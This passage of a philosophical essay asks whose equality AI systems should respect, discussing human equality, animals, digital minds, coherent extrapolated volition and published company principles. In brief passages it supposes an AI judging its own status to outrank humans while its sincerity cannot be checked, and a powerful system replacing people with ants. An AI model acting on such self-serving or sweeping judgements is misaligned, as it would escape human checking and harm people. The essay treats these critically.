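A model might be well suited to reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance because it has no class or nationality to forget. Neuman took this possibility seriously but did not assume that models are impartial. He suggested asking a model to judge the same policy with no assigned identity, with an identity such as employer or worker, and from behind the veil. He would also replace familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specify each group's income, health and size. If the model's judgement changes when only the names are switched from invented to real, it is responding to the names. His draft does not report any results from these tests.

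In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how AI models value lives. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They then fitted a scale of value to the answers and used it to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

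The figure would be alarming if it described how the model would act, but the method makes a strong assumption by forcing the model to choose between two lives without letting it answer that they count the same. A slight but consistent preference can then turn into a large ratio once researchers fit a scale to it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about values changed with the format of the question. A hospital that planned to use a model to rank patients would learn more by giving it pairs of realistic medical files that differed only in the patient's nationality.

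### Principles that companies publish

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. It includes fairness, justice and equality among many values for the model to weigh. It compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides, and it favours conduct that a wide range of people could reasonably accept. This is close to Gabriel's approach, because it bases even-handedness on the model's role and on what people could accept. Because of her job, a civil servant should answer the siblings' letters without first asking which of them is the better reasoner.

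OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, asks them to treat similar cases consistently and apply the same standards across languages, cultures and political views, so that users and developers can rely on this consistency. Westen's objection applies here, since the model needs a further standard to tell which cases are similar. The siblings' questions about their father are similar if judged by the medical facts, but different if judged by the religion of the person asking.

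Both companies give practical reasons for treating people alike, based on the system's role and its reliability, and neither requires a theory of equal worth. But these reasons explain only how a system should behave once somebody has chosen its principles. A civil servant's neutrality is valuable partly because voters chose the government she serves, whereas voters did not choose the companies.

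In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov suggested worrying less about how people can take part in training AI and more about how those it affects can hold it to account. Unelected officials already make many controversial decisions, such as how much risk a new car may pose to pedestrians. People have reason to accept these decisions because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others may challenge. A company that publishes its principles goes some way towards giving such reasons, but it is subject to comparable oversight only if a legislature or regulator can make it change those principles.

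Accountability of this kind would bring AI systems closer to equality before the law, since anyone could demand reasons from the company and appeal to the same authority. But it would be more useful to some people than to others. If an AI system denied both siblings a loan, the engineer could probably find the flaw in its reasoning and write a persuasive complaint. Her brother, who struggles to understand contracts, might need someone to explain the decision and help him challenge it.

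## Should an AI's principle of equality depend on capacities?

Policies X, Y and Z affected exactly 100 people, and every aggregation rule started from that list, which somebody had to draw up. If policy Z would also flood a valley full of wild horses, or delete an AI assistant that might have experiences of its own, the system needs some basis for deciding whether to count them, and no method of adding up votes or benefits can provide one.

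A developer could set the scope of an AI system's principle of equality in at least three ways. She could give the system a capacity criterion, such as the ability to reason or to feel pain, and let it work out who meets it. She could stipulate that all human beings count equally, whatever they can do. Or she could have the system follow the scope that courts, legislatures and other human institutions set, and change when they change it. Under all three designs, the system would normally treat the engineer and her brother alike, but the designs differ on how it should treat people with severe cognitive disabilities, machines more able than any human, and animals that vastly outnumber us.

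### People who would fail the test

Suppose a health service uses an AI system to plan care and tells it to give equal weight to everyone who can reason about their own life. The system might then give Kittay's daughter Sesha no weight. If the criterion is instead the ability to feel pain, the system will give equal weight to Sesha, but also to every cow.

In *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, McMahan (2009) explained why philosophers had brought people with very limited cognitive capacities into the debate about animals. Most people believe that these human beings are as inviolable as anyone else. The philosophers, who wanted better treatment for animals, held that belief fixed and argued that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent with it. But an AI system that sought consistency without holding any belief fixed could remove the inconsistency by treating people with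 very limited cognitive capacities, such as Sesha, worse.

Vehmas and Curtis, in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, hold that most people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities are persons in the morally significant sense. If so, a criterion of personhood excludes fewer people than its critics fear, but it may still exclude some, and an AI applying it would have to identify them. An AI that judged 8 billion people with 99.9 percent accuracy would misjudge 8 million, probably including many who cannot speak for themselves.

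A rule that all humans count avoids these mistakes, because the system hardly ever has to examine anyone. A developer might also believe that people owe their worth to their ability to reason, and still tell the system to count every human being because she doesn't trust it to judge who can reason. The capacity would then justify the rule without being part of it, so it couldn't become the kind of test Phillips feared.

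An AI system that follows human institutions would protect Sesha wherever the law does, and the law protects her from assault nearly everywhere. But a care-planning system tied to UK law would have had to reconsider MIG's safeguards as soon as the Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*. A system designed the same way could carry out a much more serious exclusion under a worse government.

### Could a machine have a higher status than a person?

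Even if status depends on reasoning, an AI system that reasons far better than any human might not outrank us. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that better reasoning could give a being a higher status than persons have. On his view, persons are beings who can act on reasons and answer to one another for what they do. Anyone who reaches this threshold has the same status, so a being that reasons better is an enhanced person with the same status as any other. Buchanan later added that superior beings might be more admirable than us without having a higher status.

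Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replied with Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a *strong threshold*, no improvement in a capacity affects status. Above a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements don't affect status, but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds. Students of differing ability share an intermediate Spanish class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class.

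Suppose again that the engineer scores 80 for reasoning, her brother 40, and the threshold for personhood is 30. The siblings are equals under both a strong and a weak threshold. If a machine scores 8,000, it is also their equal under a strong threshold, but under a weak one it might rank above them. The equality of all existing people is consistent with both views, so it can't show that Buchanan is right.

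Buchanan also held that persons are inviolable, and it is hard to see how any being could have stronger protection than that. McMahan answered that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the sacrifice of a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If it would be right to sacrifice one innocent person to save enough others, there could be a being of higher status whom nobody may sacrifice even to save that many people.

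The remaining difficulty is that nobody has convincingly described what a higher status would depend on. Buchanan took this as a reason to doubt that there is one. Agar replied that we should expect the criterion to be hard to describe. If it is a form of reasoning, then anyone who fully understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the higher status. He also thought it improbable that there were no statuses above ours. His point about difficulty explains why our failure to describe a higher status is weak evidence against one, but it gives little evidence for one. Sheep don't understand accountability, but that doesn't show that there is something beyond accountability that we fail to understand.

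Agar suggested that we should in principle defer to sincere beings with much greater cognitive powers, as students defer to mathematicians who tell them that 0.999… equals 1. The comparison is weak when an AI system judges its own status. Mathematicians gain nothing from the students' agreement, and others can check their proofs. An AI system that applied a capacity criterion to itself and reported that it outranked us would have a stake in the result, and we might have no way to check its sincerity.

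Other philosophers have found Buchanan's position unstable. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argued that Buchanan's reply to the worry about higher beings fails, but offered his own. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further and argues that people who base status on respect for persons are committed to a higher status for radically enhanced ones. Agar concluded that the needs of beings with higher status would take precedence over ours, but that we have no duty to create such beings and can avoid their needs by not creating them.

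A developer who stipulates human equality can protect people without resolving this dispute, because the brother's equal standing then doesn't depend on what the machine can do. A developer who uses a capacity criterion must include a strong threshold and trust a system that may be more intelligent than she is to keep applying it.

### Equal status and much larger claims

Machines might make heavy demands on us even without a higher moral status than ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) called a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. They focused on the less controversial case of a *super-beneficiary*, which gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do, need no housing or medicine, and enjoy pleasures that never fade through boredom. It might also have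 wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a certain red button at least once.

Suppose the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The choice is then between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. If the digital minds are conscious and each month of life counts the same, equal consideration favours them by 120 to 1, even without assuming that they are worth more than people.

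Ordinary political equality would cause similar trouble, because software is easy to copy. If a country of 10 million people pays everyone 1,000 dollars a month, and 990 million digital minds acquire the same right, the same budget pays 10 dollars each. The digital minds would also have 99 percent of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom argued that we would change our rules if humans could duplicate themselves at will, perhaps by making people share their vote with their copies. Such a rule could apply to humans and machines alike, so it would not be mere prejudice against machines.

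*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this argument confuses one individual who outweighs a person with a crowd that outweighs many people. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because a society could deal with the crowd by limiting how many minds anyone may create, but that would not help against a single mind that could benefit from everything we have. When researchers asked forecasters to suppose that the first digital mind was created by 2040, most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare in the following ten years.

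Shulman and Bostrom proposed a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans might also do very well, depending on how much the economy grows. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 percent of it would be 100 times what the whole world has now. If they made it only 1,000 times larger, humans would have a tenth of what they have now. The compromise would also have to hold once digital minds were more powerful than humans.

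Two principles that Shulman and Bostrom endorsed count against excluding machines merely for being machines. Under these principles, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. An exact computer emulation of the engineer's brain, if it were conscious, would therefore have her moral status, so stipulating that only humans count would contradict the principles. But the principles don't determine which machines are conscious, and they give little guidance on a machine that differs greatly from any person.

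### Twenty quadrillion ants

In *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Roger Dearnaley asked whose interests an AI system should serve once we know how to give it a goal. One of his test cases was a powerful system that gives every sentient creature the same moral worth. There are about 20 quadrillion ants and 8 billion people, or 2.5 million ants per person. If each counts equally, human welfare makes up almost none of the total.

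Dearnaley then tried weighting creatures by their brains. As a rough estimate, a human has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and an ant has 10⁸. The performance of artificial neural networks rises roughly with the logarithm of their size, so he first used the logarithm of the number of synapses, which gives a human 14 units and an ant 8. Other weightings produce very different totals:

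| How much one ant counts | Total weight of ants for each unit of human weight |
|---|---:|
| The same as a human | 2,500,000 |
| By logarithm of synapses, 8/14 of a human | About 1,430,000 |
| By number of synapses, a millionth of a human | 2.5 |
| By resources needed, a ten-millionth of a human | 0.25 |

Ants still collectively outweigh humans if each creature's weight is directly proportional to its number of synapses, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. If a human has 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁴, humans lead by 1.2 to 1. Dearnaley thought that only weighting creatures in proportion to the resources they need would avoid favouring either small or large animals. He admitted that he had no moral reason for this weighting except that it gave the result he wanted. Excluding every species with fewer than 10⁹ synapses would remove nearly all insects, but he considered that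 arbitrary too.

He feared that a system with the equal weighting would replace most of humanity with ants, because the resources that support one person could support millions of them. Equal worth leads to that conclusion only if the system also maximises total value and treats the creation of new ants as a gain that can make up for the loss of existing people. A system that gave each existing creature some protection, but saw no value in adding more creatures, would have no reason to replace people with ants.

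Singer compares interests rather than assigning every sentient being the same worth, and if ants feel anything, their interests may be much weaker than ours. But ants are so numerous that, if a policy affected all ants and all humans, their interests would outweigh ours in total whenever the average ant had more than one 2.5-millionth as much at stake as the average person. If there were only a 10 percent chance that ants feel anything, that threshold would rise only to one 250,000th. A developer who adopts Singer's principle therefore needs some estimate of what an ant can feel, and nobody has a reliable one.

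Academic moral philosophers probably do not broadly agree that all sentient beings have equal worth, although Dearnaley had heard that they do. Kagan and Buchanan, for example, both give people a higher status than animals. Many philosophers do accept the weaker view that any being that can suffer has some moral claim on us, but someone can hold that view and still think an ant counts for almost nothing.

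### What would humanity want if it knew more?

A developer who can't decide how much ants count might leave the question to a wiser version of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely advanced AI should do what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator has only lemonade, you bring lemonade, because he would have asked for that if he had looked. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone. The system would act only where people's improved wishes mostly agree, so it would stop a disaster that nearly everyone would want to avoid but leave personal choices, such as what to eat, to each person.

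Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out Yudkowsky's reasons for starting from all living humans, each with equal weight. If it is right to protect other mammals, better-informed people will want to protect them, and the AI will do so. If protecting them is a mistake, giving them a share of control from the start would make the mistake hard to undo. We also don't know what an animal would want if it were wiser, and we might regret having given it power. Yudkowsky saw that both arguments could equally justify consulting only the people who build the AI, since they might be wrong to include everyone else and might regret what everyone else turned out to want.

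Yudkowsky therefore relied mainly on a third, political reason. Living humans can support the project, oppose it or resent being left out, and "everyone alive" is a boundary they could agree on in advance. Animals can't take part in such an agreement. Small children and people who have never heard of AI can't either, but he included them because leaving them out would be unkind, their relatives might object, and they will live in the future the system shapes. These reasons would also cover Sesha, and none of them depends on her abilities.

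A reader of the Arbital page replied that equal weight for living humans is not the only obvious boundary. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist could propose including the dead. Equal weight would also reduce the influence of most of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a serious objection if the aim is only to avoid conflict. To answer it, Yudkowsky must also appeal to fairness, and so to something like the equality the boundary was supposed to express.

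Giving everyone the same influence can also help the worst people. Suppose negotiations over the future start from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator, and 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If a good future is worth +1 and the future that the 1 percent want is worth −100, the lottery's expected value for the other 99 percent is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. The majority would give up almost everything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepted that it rules out such a lottery as the starting point.

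He also considered the possibility that 90 percent of people, even when fully informed, would want to own artificial beings as slaves. His tentative solution was to let the project's contributors veto the result. After a veto, the system would consult everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. This might save the slaves, but it gives the contributors a power over the outcome that nobody else has.

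### Should animals have a direct say?

The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should include every sentient being, present or future. He compares Yudkowsky's version, which consults only humans, to one that consults only men. Well-informed men might want to treat women fairly, but few people would accept this as a reason to leave women out. The danger for animals is greater, because people already cause enormous suffering in factory farms for small benefits. A system that served only human wishes might spread such suffering through space, or create vast numbers of digital minds and neglect them. Moret argues that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough to include a being.

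Yudkowsky could answer that women can say what they want, while an ant that understood the arguments about its own future would hardly be an ant. Moret replies that people can't work out their own fully informed wishes either, so the system would have to model them in both cases. He also denies that predators' violent desires would do much harm, since their victims' desires not to suffer would count against them. That is plausible for suffering, which almost any animal would want to avoid. It is less convincing for the many other decisions a powerful system would make, such as those about cities or schools, because 20 quadrillion ants might have wishes about them that nobody can foresee.

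Moret would let new beings count only once they exist, and would leave the decision to create them to those who already count, so that the system doesn't create billions of easily satisfied minds just to satisfy them. He concedes that trying to include all sentient beings might be worse in practice, because opponents might react against it, or because the system might create many digital minds and fail to notice that they were suffering.

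Much of this dispute is about giving animals influence, but they mostly need protection. The law already protects newborn babies without giving them a vote. An AI system could likewise have a duty to avoid causing animals severe pain without modelling what an ant would want if it were wiser. Moret would worry that people would write that duty narrowly, as they have written most laws on farming. His worry is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason to make the duty strong as to give animals a vote.

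### Does it matter whether a mind evolved?

In *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, Dearnaley proposed giving moral worth to evolved sapient beings, provided that we can cooperate with them. Evolution gave such beings goals of their own, so if we refuse to treat an intelligent species as equals, it will eventually object, possibly with powerful weapons. This resembles Hobbes's argument. Dearnaley considers AI systems different because people can design them to share human goals. A properly designed AI would not want moral worth for itself, so it would lose nothing by not having it.

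The proposal leaves out ants and well-designed machines, but includes intelligent aliens, whom a purely human rule would exclude. It may also leave out Sesha if it requires each individual to be sapient. If belonging to a sapient species is enough, the proposal faces McMahan's objection to the appeal to kinds. Animals would still be protected indirectly, because people dislike seeing them suffer. On that view, public bullfighting can be a crime while slaughter in an abattoir is not, because the rules depend on human feelings and not on what happens to the animal.

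One of Dearnaley's readers pointed out that people have partly designed dogs through breeding, while nobody designed wolves, and that the two still seem to be moral equals. Shulman and Bostrom's principle about origins implies the same. Dearnaley can reply that an AI and a person also differ in what they want, but then the important difference is in their desires rather than their origins. It is also not clear that a being loses its claims by not wanting them. If someone bred human servants who sincerely wanted no rights, most people would object to the breeding and would still think it wrong to hurt the servants.

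### Fixing the rule or leaving it open

The main argument for stipulating that all humans are equal is that no discovery about anyone's mind can then undermine their equality. The main objection is that the people who write the rule may be wrong about whom it leaves out. Moret asks us to imagine that an earlier generation had set the scope of equality for a powerful AI system by what seemed natural at the time, which would have excluded many powerless humans.

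Some of this danger comes from confusing "all humans count equally" with "only humans count". A developer can make the first principle permanent and leave the second open. But equality among humans doesn't guarantee that they get much. Suppose the system keeps every person's weight at 1 and later admits ants at a weight of one 10,000th. People still count equally with one another, but the ants together outweigh them by 250 to 1. To protect people from being outweighed in this way, the rule has to guarantee them certain rights or a minimum share, as Shulman and Bostrom's compromise does, as well as equal weight.

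Human institutions have already begun to decide the legal status of nonhumans. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to recognise AI systems, animals, land or bodies of water as legal persons, so a river can't have the legal status there that it can have in New Zealand. Neither law makes an exception for a machine that turns out to be conscious, though a later legislature could repeal either of them. An Ohio bill of 2025 also proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can decide who may own property or sue, but declaring a machine nonsentient doesn't change whether it can feel.

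Some companies treat the factual question as open. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its AI models in April 2025. That August it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests. Its January 2026 constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. These measures take little effort and don't require anyone to decide whether a model is a person's equal. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its products, which is one reason to want outsiders to examine the evidence.

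Leaving the principle's scope to human institutions assumes that humans will be the ones to revise it. The overview of *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* warns that human values change over time and that AI will inevitably have a great deal of influence on how. Before a legislature votes on whether AI systems or farm animals deserve more protection, its members and their voters may well ask an AI system for advice. A developer could tell the system to set out the arguments without recommending an answer, but the system would still have to choose which arguments to include.
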